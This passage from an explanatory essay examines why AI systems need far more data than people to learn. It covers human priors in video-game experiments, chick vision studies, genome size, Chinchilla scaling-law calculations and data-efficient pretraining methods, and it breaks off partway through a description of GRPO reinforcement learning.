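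Real events also differ from one another in ways that practice games don't. AlphaStar could play thousands of matches from the same starting position, so good and bad luck largely averaged out. A candidate who wins can't rerun the election without the television ads to see whether the ads mattered. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* makes this point about court cases and new businesses too. A learner in these fields may therefore need more examples to work out which of its actions helped, which increases n while r is already low.

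Early mistakes are another obstacle. AlphaZero began by playing random moves, and its losses harmed no one. No hospital would let a system choose treatments at random, so a medical system has to be fairly competent before it can gather any experience of its own. An accurate enough world model would let it make its early mistakes in simulation, but developers would first have to build that model from the same slow and limited supply of real cases.

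## What people already know when they start

AlphaZero could begin with random moves because losing did no harm, but people rarely start that way. A teenager in a first driving lesson already knows that cars are solid, that a child might run into the road and what a red light means. The LessWrong post that disputes Byrnes's reading of the sample-efficiency gap argues that the most shocking comparisons are unfair because they compare a person with almost two decades of experience with a network that starts with random weights. If the argument is right, much of what looks like efficient learning is prior knowledge, and a network with equally good prior knowledge should learn about as quickly.

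### Why a good prior saves data

Suppose a player is trying to open a door in an unfamiliar video game. A player who knows about doors might consider eight possibilities, such as finding a key or pressing a switch, while one who knows nothing about them might have to consider a million, including jumping three times beside the second ladder. If every test rules out half of the remaining possibilities, the first player needs 3 tests and the second needs 20, because 2³ is 8 and 2²⁰ is about a million. Each halving provides one *bit* of information. Most real tests provide less. At a tenth of a bit per test, the first player would need 30 tests and the second would need 200.

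A prior can help without ruling anything out. Under Bayes' rule, a learner updates the odds of a hypothesis like this:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. A player who gives the right answer a 1 in 8 chance needs a ratio of only 7 to reach even odds. A player who starts from 1 in a million needs a ratio of about a million, or 20 bits. A bad prior is worse than ignorance, because a player who gives the right answer a 1 in a billion chance needs 30 bits.

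The ignorant player's list of hypotheses is 125,000 times as long, but an ideal learner needs only about seven times as much information to find the right one. So a longer list can't by itself explain why machines need thousands of times more experience than people. A commenter on the LessWrong post similarly notes that Solomonoff induction, an idealized method that considers every possible program, needs little data unless what it is learning is very complicated, but needs infinite computing power. Real learners can't check every hypothesis, and they waste a lot of experience if they don't know what to try. Good priors help with both problems.

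*Learning fast and slow* (Meister, 2022) also measures animal learning in bits. A female mouse remembers the scent of her mate, and the scent of a strange male can later end her pregnancy. She has to learn roughly one bit for this, because the rest of the response is innate. Learning a route through a maze can take 9 bits, enough to pick one path out of 512.

### Taking away what players know

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, tested how much people rely on prior knowledge by making it useless. They built a simple platform game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and angry pink monsters, picks up a key and takes it to a door. They changed how the game looked but kept the layout and shortest solution the same. A different group of 120 people played each version. The players knew the arrow keys controlled the game, but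 nobody told them the goal.

| Version of the game | Minutes to finish | Deaths | Distinct game states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Ladders require an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Objects and ladders appear as plain colored blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Background looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Objects have misleading appearances, such as coins for monsters | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
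| Same confusing background, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Plain blocks hidden among many decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All of these visual cues masked at once | 20 | 40 | About 27,000 |

Rotating the screen so that things fell sideways, or reversing the arrow keys, raised the time to about 3 minutes.

In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players did. Hiding the blocks among decoys made the game even harder, because players could no longer tell which places were worth visiting. With all the visual cues masked, people moved almost at random, and many reported that they could finish only by memorizing the level. So many gave up that the researchers had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25. The 20-minute average may therefore understate how hard this version was.

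The full game was too difficult for the learning programs of the time, so Dubey and colleagues tested one on a smaller game. The program used reinforcement learning with a built-in reward for curiosity. Hiding what objects were, where they were or which surfaces could support the player made no significant difference, but the program took nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked alike. The researchers attribute this to its convolutional network, which applies the same pattern detectors across the whole image and so has a built-in prior for visual similarity.

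The experiment shows that people depend heavily on priors, but not that priors explain the whole gap. On the small game, people needed about 3,000 actions with the normal graphics and 6,500 with unfamiliar textures. The program needed around 4 million either way, so changing the textures cut the human advantage from about 1,300-fold to 600-fold. If masking everything slowed people by a factor of 11 on the small game, as it did on the large one, they would need about 33,000 actions, and the program would still need about 120 times as many.

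Some of that remainder also comes from prior knowledge. Even in the hardest version in the table, players knew that things fall, that the left arrow moves the character left and that games have goals. Dubey and colleagues built an even harder version with reversed gravity and scrambled keys, and found it extremely difficult to play even after playing an earlier version hundreds of times. The program was also an early one, and later ones need far less practice.

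Prior knowledge can also make people do worse. In another small game, a robot stood near a princess and the researchers hid rewards in the empty space around them. All 30 human players assumed that the princess was the goal and walked straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### Giving a program human-like priors

The opposite experiment is to give a machine the knowledge that people have. Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) did this in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* with a program called EMPA. They tested it on 90 simple Atari-style games and compared it with 300 people. Every object appeared as a colored block, so nobody could recognize a key or a monster by sight.

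EMPA receives a list of the objects on the screen, their positions and what happens when they collide, rather than raw pixels. It assumes that a game consists of kinds of objects that move in certain ways, rules for what happens when two kinds touch, and conditions for winning and losing. Its hypotheses are short programs that describe complete games in these terms. After each step, it uses Bayes' rule to favor the descriptions that best explain what has happened. To learn more, it plans ways to bring together objects that it hasn't yet seen touch. It also plans how to win by using its best description to simulate the game.

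With ten kinds of objects, a game has more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible descriptions, and EMPA initially treats them all as equally likely. Identifying the right one takes about 125 bits of information. People usually finished these games within 1,000 actions, so learning an eighth of a bit per action would be enough. The built-in assumptions had already narrowed the problem to one that a fast learner could manage.

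Tsividis and colleagues measured each player's efficiency as the share of levels completed multiplied by the number of levels completed per step. EMPA was within a factor of ten of human efficiency on 79 of the 90 games, and better than people on about two-thirds. Double DQN, a standard deep reinforcement learning program, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In one game, the player pushes boxes into holes to clear a path to a key. EMPA won all five levels in under 1,000 steps. Double DQN took 250,000 steps to win two levels and did not win the other three within a million steps.

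EMPA's prior knowledge of what games are like was not enough on its own. When the researchers replaced its planned exploration with mostly random exploration, it failed badly on many games. Weakening the planner caused failures too. Planned exploration and planning depend on the prior knowledge, since a program can't plan to touch a new kind of object unless it divides the screen into objects. But they are also algorithms, so it is hard to say how much of EMPA's efficiency came from prior knowledge alone.

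Commenters on the LessWrong post disagree about what this result means for neural networks. One objected that EMPA isn't a deep learning system, so it is no evidence about deep learning's inefficiency. Another replied that if a known type of algorithm matches people once it has informative priors, then much of human efficiency must lie in the priors. EMPA does show what good priors can do, but programmers wrote its priors by hand and tested it on games written in the same description language it uses for its hypotheses. The result doesn't show that a network could learn equally useful priors from raw experience. Tsividis and colleagues leave that question open, along with whether their approach would work in environments that fit its assumptions less well.

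### Raising chicks and networks on the same data

A newborn animal has had no time to learn about the world, so it makes a fairer comparison with an untrained network. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, used results from chicks hatched in the dark. Each chick spent its first week alone in a chamber where the only object was a virtual one on a screen, turning through a 60-degree range of views. In the second week, the chicks saw that object from 11 new ranges of views on one screen and an unfamiliar object on another. They spent more time near the familiar object, which showed that they could still recognize it.

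The researchers then rebuilt the chamber in a video game engine and recorded 80,000 images from a virtual animal moving through it. They used these images to train vision transformers, which are similar to language models but process images. Transformers have no built-in assumption that nearby parts of an image belong together. The main training method taught the networks to form similar internal representations of images that appeared within 300 milliseconds of each other. This works because an animal usually sees the same object from one moment to the next. Most of the trained networks matched or beat the chicks at recognizing the object from new angles.

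The recording lasted a little over two hours at ten images per second. Pandey and colleagues estimate that a chick takes in around 430,000 images on its first day, if its visual system learns from a new one every tenth of a second while the chick is awake. The networks had less footage than a chick gets in a day, but they went through it 100 times, for 8 million images in total, compared with about 3 million in a chick's first week.

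The test also gave the networks help that the chicks didn't get. The researchers froze each network and trained a simple classifier on top of it, using 11,000 labeled images of both objects. In the main test, these images covered 11 of the 12 ranges of views, while the chicks had no labels and had seen just one range. The networks still performed on par with the chicks when the classifier trained on a single range, and a version with no labels did better than chance. So the result is good evidence that a general-purpose network can learn to recognize objects from roughly the data a newborn gets. It is weaker evidence that networks are as efficient as chicks at the whole task, and it covers only one fairly basic skill.

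The chick experiments suggest that some important priors are easy to acquire. Dubey and colleagues note that infants have a basic notion of objects by two months, but don't recognize individual objects quickly and accurately until 18 to 24 months. In the platform game, adults' performance suffered more when they couldn't see which things were objects than when they couldn't see what the objects were. The most useful priors seem to come first, either because they are innate or because a few weeks of looking around are enough to learn them.

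### What evolution could have stored

The human genome is too small for evolution to have passed on a trained network, although evolution is sometimes described as the human equivalent of pretraining. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs, and each is one of four possibilities, or 2 bits, which makes 750 megabytes. (Patel's figure of 3 gigabytes in *The data black hole at the center of AI* is the size at one byte per base pair.) Leading models take up terabytes. Only 1 to 2% of the genome codes for proteins, and the genome has to describe the rest of the body as well as the brain. The brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, so the whole genome amounts to one bit for every 17,000 of them.

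But useful priors can be very small. In the door example, picking out the eight plausible answers from a list of a million takes at most 160 bits, or 20 bytes. The genome is too small to specify the strength of every synapse, but it has plenty of room for rules that make learning easier. *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025) reports an experiment that combined simulated natural selection with learning during each network's lifetime. Networks produced by selection alone performed about as well as ordinary ones, but they learned faster afterward.

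Evolution could have encoded a good architecture, meaning the way neurons are arranged and connected. This takes little space, because the same pattern can repeat many times. Architecture made some difference in the chick experiment, where convolutional networks beat the best type of transformer by 7.3%. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Branwen doubts that architecture explains much of the human advantage, because researchers have failed to find major new mutations behind human intelligence and the human brain increasingly looks like a larger primate brain. Ravens and parrots are also clever, with small brains of a different design. This makes a uniquely human architecture unlikely, but mammals and birds could still share some advantage over current networks.

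Another possibility is that the brain has a better learning rule. Artificial networks learn by *backpropagation*, which works backward from an error to calculate how much each weight contributed to it. Real neurons probably can't do this exactly, because each synapse has access only to local information. Researchers have proposed many rules that neurons could follow, beginning with the psychologist Donald Hebb in 1949. According to Branwen, these rules perform at best about as well as backpropagation. Hinton has suggested that GPT-4 may have a "much better learning algorithm than us".

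This is evidence against the rules researchers have thought of so far, and nobody knows which rule the brain uses. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind neuroscientist who now runs the nonprofit Convergent Research, discussed the possibilities with Patel in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, might use a crude version of backpropagation. It might also learn to predict any part of its input from any other part, whereas a language model mainly predicts the next token.

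Marblestone himself guesses that evolution mainly shaped the brain's reward and loss functions, the signals that define success for a learner. Next-token prediction is a very simple loss function. Marblestone suggests that the brain has many such functions, which switch on in different areas and at different ages. A baby whose brain rewards it for looking at faces and copying sounds will seek out experiences that help it learn language, without first having to find out whether talking helps it survive. Patel adds that such signals would fit easily into a small genome, because a reward function can be a single line of code.

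An innate reward also has to work for things our ancestors never encountered. Marblestone borrows an explanation from Byrnes, who divides the brain into a part that learns and a mostly hardwired part that steers it. Suppose the hardwired part has a crude spider detector that makes a person flinch when something small and dark skitters toward them. The learning part learns to predict the flinch using everything the person knows, so it becomes a much more sophisticated detector. Eventually the words "there's a spider on your back" are enough to make the person flinch.

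Some biological evidence supports this view. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, Marblestone's essay in Asterisk, cites a 2023 study which found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, which largely belong to the hardwired part. The essay also describes young songbirds, whose dopamine neurons respond when a note comes closer to the song they are copying. When a bird sings to a potential mate, its brain suppresses these error signals. These findings support the idea that brains have elaborate innate teaching signals, but they don't measure how much data those signals save, and Marblestone calls the idea a hunch.

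Byrnes, whose theory Marblestone relies on, doesn't think rewards explain what people can do. In the comments on *We need a field of reward function design*, Byrnes writes that people, unlike language models, can start and run innovative companies, but "not because of their reward functions". Byrnes expects that even superintelligence would need only a quite simple reward function. On this view, people's abilities come from the brain's learning algorithm, and rewards mostly determine what a system ends up wanting.

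### Learning the next skill

Patel points out that adding a skill to a pretrained model's weights still takes far more teaching than an experienced programmer needs to learn a new language. This is evidence against the idea that pretraining makes up for evolution and childhood, because if it did, the model should need little data to learn its next skill.

In a reply to the LessWrong post, Byrnes makes a similar argument about driving. Byrnes accepts that it is unfair to compare a teenager's 30 hours of practice with all of Waymo's training data, because the teenager also has years of life experience. But suppose a general learning algorithm spent 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then practiced for 30 hours in a real car. Byrnes says that no known algorithm would then drive as well as a person, and that if one existed, companies would have used it,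 since this would be much easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done. Good priors may explain why 30 hours is enough for a teenager, but then the teenager's brain must be unusually good at building priors from ordinary life.

A commenter on *We need a field of reward function design* points out that engineers have spent more than a century redesigning cars, signs and road rules to suit human abilities. Many early drivers, though experienced adults, did things that would get a self-driving car taken off the road today. Teenagers now start with useful prior knowledge and learn on roads designed to suit it. This may help explain why driving is easy for people, but it applies much less well to other skills they learn quickly, such as operating an unfamiliar robot arm.

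The LessWrong post agrees that some algorithmic ideas are missing, especially for training good world models, but its author doubts they will be very exotic. The post gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing program, EfficientZero V2, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. This version would need over a thousand times as much memory as Tesla's current onboard computer. If the two years were continuous, they would be 17,500 hours, almost 600 times as much driving as the teenager needs. But an 18-year-old has been awake for about 105,000 hours, so the program would have only a sixth as much experience overall.

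## Whether bigger models or better training would close the gap

Larger networks generally need less data to reach the same performance, so models may learn inefficiently partly because they are too small. *The data black hole at the center of AI* estimates that leading models have roughly 5 trillion parameters. The brain has 100 trillion synapses, so if one synapse does about as much as one parameter, these models are 20 times smaller than the brain. Researchers have measured how size and data affect a language model's performance, and we can use their results to estimate roughly how much data a brain-sized model would save.

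### The Chinchilla law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted a formula to the results:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the *loss*, which measures how badly the model predicts text. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 1.86 means that the model is about as uncertain as someone choosing among e^1.86, or 6.4, equally likely tokens.
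- N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.
- E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable.
- A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters (the size term).
- B/D^β is the extra loss from having a limited amount of training text (the data term).

A and B set the sizes of the two terms, and α and β set how quickly they shrink. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With these values, doubling the training text reduces the data term by only 18%. The law is named after Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained on 1.4 trillion tokens to test their advice. Chinchilla beat Gopher, a model four times its size trained with the same amount of computing power.

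Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the constants published by Hoffmann and colleagues fit the data poorly. They recovered 240 of the original results from the colors of the dots in a chart and refitted the formula. The original team's fitting software had stopped too early, and rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 had made the predictions worse. The corrected constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. They imply that the best ratio for a fixed computing budget is about 20 training tokens per parameter, which Hoffmann and colleagues used to train Chinchilla, rather than the roughly 70 implied by the published constants.

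### How much data an infinitely large model would save

If N is infinite, the size term disappears. The model can then have a larger data term, and therefore less data, and still reach the same loss. The smaller amount of data, D′, satisfies

B/D′^β = A/N^α + B/D^β

Dividing both sides by B/D^β gives the saving:

D/D′ = (1 + R)^(1/β)

R is the original model's size term divided by its data term. For a *compute-optimal* model, one with the lowest loss for its computing budget, R equals β/α. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so on a fixed budget a 1% larger model must be trained on about 1% less data. At the best split, the gain from a slightly larger model cancels the loss from using less data, so α times the size term equals β times the data term. With the original constants, R is 0.82 and the saving is about 8.5 times, which Patel's essay rounds to 10.

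Developers often train a smaller model on much more text than is compute-optimal, because it is cheaper to run. Meta trained the 70-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens each. The 70-billion model has a size term of 0.083 and a data term of 0.084, so R is almost 1 and the saving is about 12-fold. The 8-billion model has a size term of 0.175, which raises the saving to 55-fold.

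| Model to match | Original constants | Original constants, unrounded | Corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any compute-optimal model | 8.5 times less data | 8.5 | 7 |
| 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 12 | 15 | 33 |
| 8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 55 | 78 | 166 |

The 166-fold reduction in training data is large mainly because an 8-billion-parameter model is too small to improve much from its last few trillion tokens. An infinitely large model would still need 90 billion tokens to match it, about 450 times as many as a person takes in by adulthood.

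If a compute-optimal model grew from 5 trillion parameters to a brain-sized 100 trillion, it could reach the same loss with 4 to 4.5 times less data. A synapse may well do more than a parameter, since one simulation needed an artificial network of five to eight layers to imitate a single neuron, so matching the brain might take more than 100 trillion parameters. But even an infinite number of parameters would reduce the data a compute-optimal model needs by less than a factor of ten.

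The law also gives the lowest loss that a model of any size could reach on a person's share of text, 200 million tokens. With the original constants, the data term alone is about 1.95, while the 70-billion-parameter model's entire reducible loss, from size and data together, is 0.17. An infinitely large model trained on a person's share would therefore have a loss of 3.64, equivalent to choosing among about 38 equally likely tokens, compared with about 6 for the 70-billion-parameter model. The corrected constants give 1.92 and 0.11, so the conclusion is the same. Patel's essay takes this kind of result to mean that people are "on a different scaling curve altogether".

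### How far to trust the calculation

This is a very long extrapolation. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered results from only one family of models, each trained on a single pass through its text. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that these models ranged from 57 million to 16 billion parameters and were trained on 245 million to 318 billion tokens. Llama 3.1 was trained on 47 times as much text as the top of that range. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) reports that models in extremely long training runs keep improving, but more slowly than the law predicts. If so, the 8-billion-parameter model is worse than the formula suggests, and a very large model could match it with even less data.

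The formula itself may also be wrong. It adds the size and data terms separately, so extra data reduces the loss by the same amount however large the model is. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this on 404 existing training runs and 134 of their own. The errors were largest when a model was very big or very small for its data, and an infinitely large model is the most extreme case of that. They suggest raising the sum of the two terms to a power k before adding E:

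L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

On their own runs, this cut the average error in predicting the largest models from 5.2% to 0.7%. However, E and k cancel out when two models have the same loss, which leaves the equation used above with different constants. With those constants, an infinitely large model needs about 3 to 9 times less data than a compute-optimal one to reach the same loss. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted constants to a different collection of web text, and these give a sevenfold saving. So the modest saving over compute-optimal models seems fairly robust.

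The saving is harder to interpret when comparing models with people. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Branwen points out that even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, seems to predict the next token better than people can, although people are far better at most other tasks. A person who has taken in 200 million tokens also hasn't reached the loss of a 70-billion-parameter model. So the calculation is good evidence that making current models bigger won't give them low loss on the amount of text a person takes in, but it doesn't show how much text they would need to become as competent as a person.

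### Whether self-driving networks are too small

According to Patel's essay, a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, which is 600 miles at an average of 30 miles per hour. Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles autonomously, over 300,000 times as far as the teenager. Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with software they have to supervise, about 17 million times as far as the teenager.

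According to the essay, the companies needed at least a thousand to ten thousand times as much data as a teenager, even counting the teenager's 16 years of physical experience. That is about right for Tesla but too high for Waymo. Sixteen years contain roughly 93,000 waking hours. At 30 miles per hour, Tesla's miles took 330 million hours, or 3,600 times as long, and Waymo's took about 7 million hours, or 70 times as long. These figures leave out the billions of simulated miles Waymo has also used to train its driving system. But they also overstate how much driving the systems needed, because companies keep driving after their software works and aim to do better than a new teenage driver.

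One proposed explanation for the remaining difference is that the network has to fit on the car's computer. Tesla's current computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each. The brain has about 3,000 times as many synapses as that network would have parameters. A network that small needs more data to compensate for its size, and eventually more miles of driving barely improve it. The lack of a world model can't explain the difference, because Waymo and Tesla already use simulated driving in training.

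If driving followed the same scaling law as text, and the onboard network were as overtrained as the 8-billion-parameter Llama, removing the size limit would cut the data needed by a factor of 55 to 166. That could account for most or all of Waymo's factor of 70, but Tesla would still need 20 to 65 times as much experience as the teenager. There is no particular reason to expect constants fitted to text to work for driving, so this estimate shows only that size could plausibly matter a lot when childhood is counted as experience.

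The explanation also assumes that the same network must learn and drive. A company could train a huge network in a data center on relatively few miles of driving, then train a small one to imitate it, which is called *distillation*. If size were the whole problem, this should greatly reduce the number of miles needed. It might not work when the onboard network is thousands of times smaller, because the small network might not be able to reproduce enough of the large one's skill.

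### Getting more out of the same text

Developers had little reason to use less text while they could easily collect more, but that is changing. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that each year the amount of web text grows by 3%, while the computing power developers use for pretraining grows fourfold.

The simplest solution is to train on the same text more than once. A common rule of thumb is that up to about four passes are nearly as good as the same amount of fresh text, but *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) found that the benefit levels off after fewer passes when the corpus is larger. The paper estimated how many fresh tokens each repeated token was worth, using models with 14 million to 600 million parameters. By its formula, repeating 200 million tokens endlessly helps a 300-million-parameter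 model about as much as adding fresh text 20 times the size of the corpus. For a 600-million-parameter model and 12 billion tokens, the equivalent is about four times the corpus. Extrapolated to Chinchilla and its 1.4 trillion tokens, it is only about half the corpus.

Too much repetition can also make a model worse, because it starts to memorize its training text. Kim and colleagues studied this using 200 million tokens, about as much language as a person learns from. With standard settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They fixed this by increasing *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, so a weight stays large only if the training text keeps reinforcing it. The best setting for their larger models was about 30 times the usual one, and with this change bigger models were consistently better.

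*Ensembles* brought further gains. Each ensemble averaged the predictions of several models trained on the same text, with different random starting weights and the text in a different order. This may work because a single model tends to settle on one of several useful patterns in the data, and different models settle on different ones.

| Training method, given 200 million tokens | Lowest loss | Tokens the standard method would need |
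|---|---|---|
| Standard settings, with repetition | 3.75 | 200 million |
| Strong weight decay, infinitely large model | 3.43 | 460 million |
| Strong weight decay, infinitely many infinitely large models | 3.17 | 1.03 billion |

The last two rows are extrapolations. The best ensemble that Kim and colleagues actually trained had five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, and the standard method would have needed 3.75 times as much data to match it. An ensemble takes a lot of compute to run, but Kim and colleagues distilled eight models into one an eighth of their combined size and kept 83% of the improvement.

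Kim and colleagues continued training an existing model, Llama 3.2 3B, on mathematical text. Eight models trained on 4 billion tokens and averaged together scored 40.6% on three math tests, while one model trained on 73 billion tokens scored 39.2%. Kim and colleagues count this as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency, but the 73-billion-token model used weaker settings. Using smaller batches alone raised the score of a single model trained on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%.

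Q Labs now runs a contest for this kind of training. Entrants may use only 100 million tokens of web text but unlimited computing power, and the lowest loss on new text wins. In March 2026, Q Labs announced in *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) that an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total had matched a standard model trained on a billion tokens, a tenfold gain in data efficiency within a few weeks of the contest's start. The ensemble had 180 parameters per token of training text, while Chinchilla had one parameter for every 20 tokens.

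These gains partly overlap. Kim's standard method already repeats its text, and Qin and colleagues also tuned weight decay. Even if they didn't overlap, and repetition made a person's 200 million tokens 20 times as valuable and Kim's methods multiplied that by five, the text would be worth 20 billion tokens. Llama 3.1 had 750 times as many. Kim and colleagues also estimate that their methods improve at about the same rate as the standard one as data increases, so the methods seem to multiply the value of the text by a constant.

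Byrnes objects that repetition and similar tricks don't make the comparison with people fairer. When people replay a memory, they usually pay less attention to their surroundings, so the replay takes the place of new experience. On this view, a model's extra passes over the same text should count as experience too. That way of counting is reasonable for understanding how people learn so quickly, but a developer who has run out of text only needs the extra passes to improve the model.

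### Making more training data

A developer can also use a model to write new text based on the old. In 2025, a team led by Zitong Yang described a method called *synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, in which the developer finds pairs of related documents in the corpus, trains a model to write one from the other, and uses that model to generate new documents for pretraining. In ordinary pretraining, a model learns how words relate within a document but largely misses how documents relate to one another. To write a second document on the same subject, the model has to learn the ideas the two documents share. The team tested the method on models with 3 billion and 6 billion parameters, using up to a trillion training tokens. Its improvement over repeating the original text was up to about 60% of the improvement from having 20 times as much unique text.

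*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) also reports gains from generated text. Its method beat repetition by about 4 percentage points on a model with 1.1 billion parameters, and most of the advantage remained after further training on instructions. Qin and colleagues had less success with simple paraphrasing, which helped small models with little data but, according to their formula, would be ineffective for models with 7 billion parameters or more. Their paraphrases came from a separate model that had already been trained on far more text, so even the small models' gains didn't come purely from better use of the original text.

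Generated text can be combined with ensembles. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) reports that the best loss an ensemble could reach fell by at least 0.12 with rephrased text. Unprompted text that a model generated to train a new copy of itself helped a single model but not an ensemble.

Some useful training data contains no language. In 2026, Lee and colleagues trained a network on *cellular automata* before giving it any text. These are grids of cells that change step by step according to a simple rule about each cell's neighbors, as in Conway's Game of Life. Every sequence followed a different random rule, so the network had to work out the rule from the earlier steps to predict the next one. After 160 million tokens of this, it learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as a network that started from scratch. The automata also prepared the network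 better than 1.6 billion tokens of web text did.

Most of the benefit disappeared when Lee and colleagues reset the network's attention layers, the parts that relate each token to earlier ones. The network had apparently learned a general tendency to look for rules in earlier tokens. This prior is useful, but the gain is far too small to explain much of the gap with people.

### Branwen's proposal

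Branwen proposes a more radical change, which is to train models with many trillions of parameters on small, varied and carefully filtered datasets. The *learning rate* would be very high, meaning that each training step changes the weights a lot. Current models are fairly small for the amount of text they learn from and memorize a great deal of it, whereas brains have an enormous number of connections for the amount of experience they get and forget most of the details.

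The idea is that large steps would repeatedly push the network out of solutions that depend on precise weights, such as memorized answers. Eventually they would "catapult" it into a region where small changes to the weights don't matter much. Solutions there tend to work better on new examples. The network would perform badly until near the end of training. If brains learn this way, it might explain why people remember so little of early childhood. It might also explain why children can lose a surprising amount of brain tissue and still develop well, since the brain would have far more connections than it needs.

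Branwen rates the theory "unlikely" and proposes testing it by training multi-trillion-parameter models for relatively few steps, then trying them on arithmetic and on images designed to fool them. Kim and colleagues provide some indirect support by showing that models much larger than usual for their data can keep improving with strong enough regularization. But their models were around a thousand times smaller than those Branwen proposes, and the larger of Kim's models worked best with a lower learning rate. The Chinchilla law doesn't rule the proposal out, because the law describes models trained in the ordinary way.

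### Whether progress has come from better learning

Pretraining has become much more efficient since 2019, but most reported gains are in *compute efficiency*, the number of arithmetic operations needed to reach a given level of performance, rather than *data efficiency*, the amount of text needed. One can improve while the other gets worse. The Slowrun result, for example, saves data by using more computation. Just one pass of its 18-billion-parameter ensemble through 100 million tokens takes about 36 times as much computation as training a compute-optimal model on a billion tokens.

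In *pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, tried to find out where the gains in compute efficiency came from. They chose a publicly available model design and text corpus to represent each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models with different combinations of design and corpus, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Switching from the 2019 corpus to the 2025 one reduced the computation needed for the same score by a factor of 12, while switching from GPT-2's design to that of OLMo 2, a recent open model, reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

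If the two gains were fully independent, together they would give a 44-fold saving. Patel and Han measured a 1.57-fold improvement per year when both changed at once, or only about 15-fold over six years. So the gains seem to overlap considerably, although the study found that they were roughly additive when measured in benchmark points.

A 12-fold saving in computation would reduce the number of training tokens needed by only about 3.5 times, because compute-optimal training splits the saving roughly equally between the size of the model and the amount of data. Even this may not count as learning more from less. The 2019 corpus contained about 9 billion tokens, all from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 corpus came from crawls of the whole web, with a trained classifier choosing the most useful pages. Developers had to collect far more text to find those pages,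 and the models learned more per token because the text was better.

The experiments were also small, and even the largest used almost 60,000 times less computation than Chinchilla. Patel and Han think filtering may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text too. They also think better designs were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, which small experiments can't measure. Epoch AI's estimate of total progress in pretraining software is much higher, at about 3 times a year, but very uncertain. In *the least understood driver of ai progress*, Epoch AI agrees that most of the progress might come from better data, and suggests that much of the rest might come from a few changes that help more at larger scales.

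Compute efficiency has continued to improve in 2026. The AI company Magic announced in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it had matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open model, with about 50 times less computation. If that saving were split equally between model size and data, the model would need about seven times less training text. That would be a substantial improvement, but closing a 75,000-fold gap would take almost six of them in a row.

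Better filtering can't keep producing gains indefinitely either. Most of the corpora in Patel and Han's study are selections from the same web crawl, and a developer can select the best pages only once. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) names better ways of generating synthetic data as the other main source of improvement in public corpora. Patel and Han didn't test how far synthetic data can extend a fixed supply of text, which they describe as a crucial question for whether pretraining will keep improving.

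## Learning by trial and error

A developer who runs short of text can also get data from the model's own attempts at problems, through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). But each attempt, or rollout, may run to tens of thousands of tokens, and the only feedback is whether the answer was right.

### How a model learns from its own attempts

R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a well-documented example. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains how DeepSeek took a pretrained model and improved its reasoning without giving it worked solutions to imitate. The method, *group-relative policy optimization* (GRPO), comes from an earlier DeepSeek paper, *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each problem, it works like this:

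1. The model writes 16 separate rollouts. They differ because the software picks each token at random, according to the model's probabilities.
2. A program scores each rollout. For math it compares the final answer with the known one, and for programming it runs tests. The model also gets some reward for using the required format.
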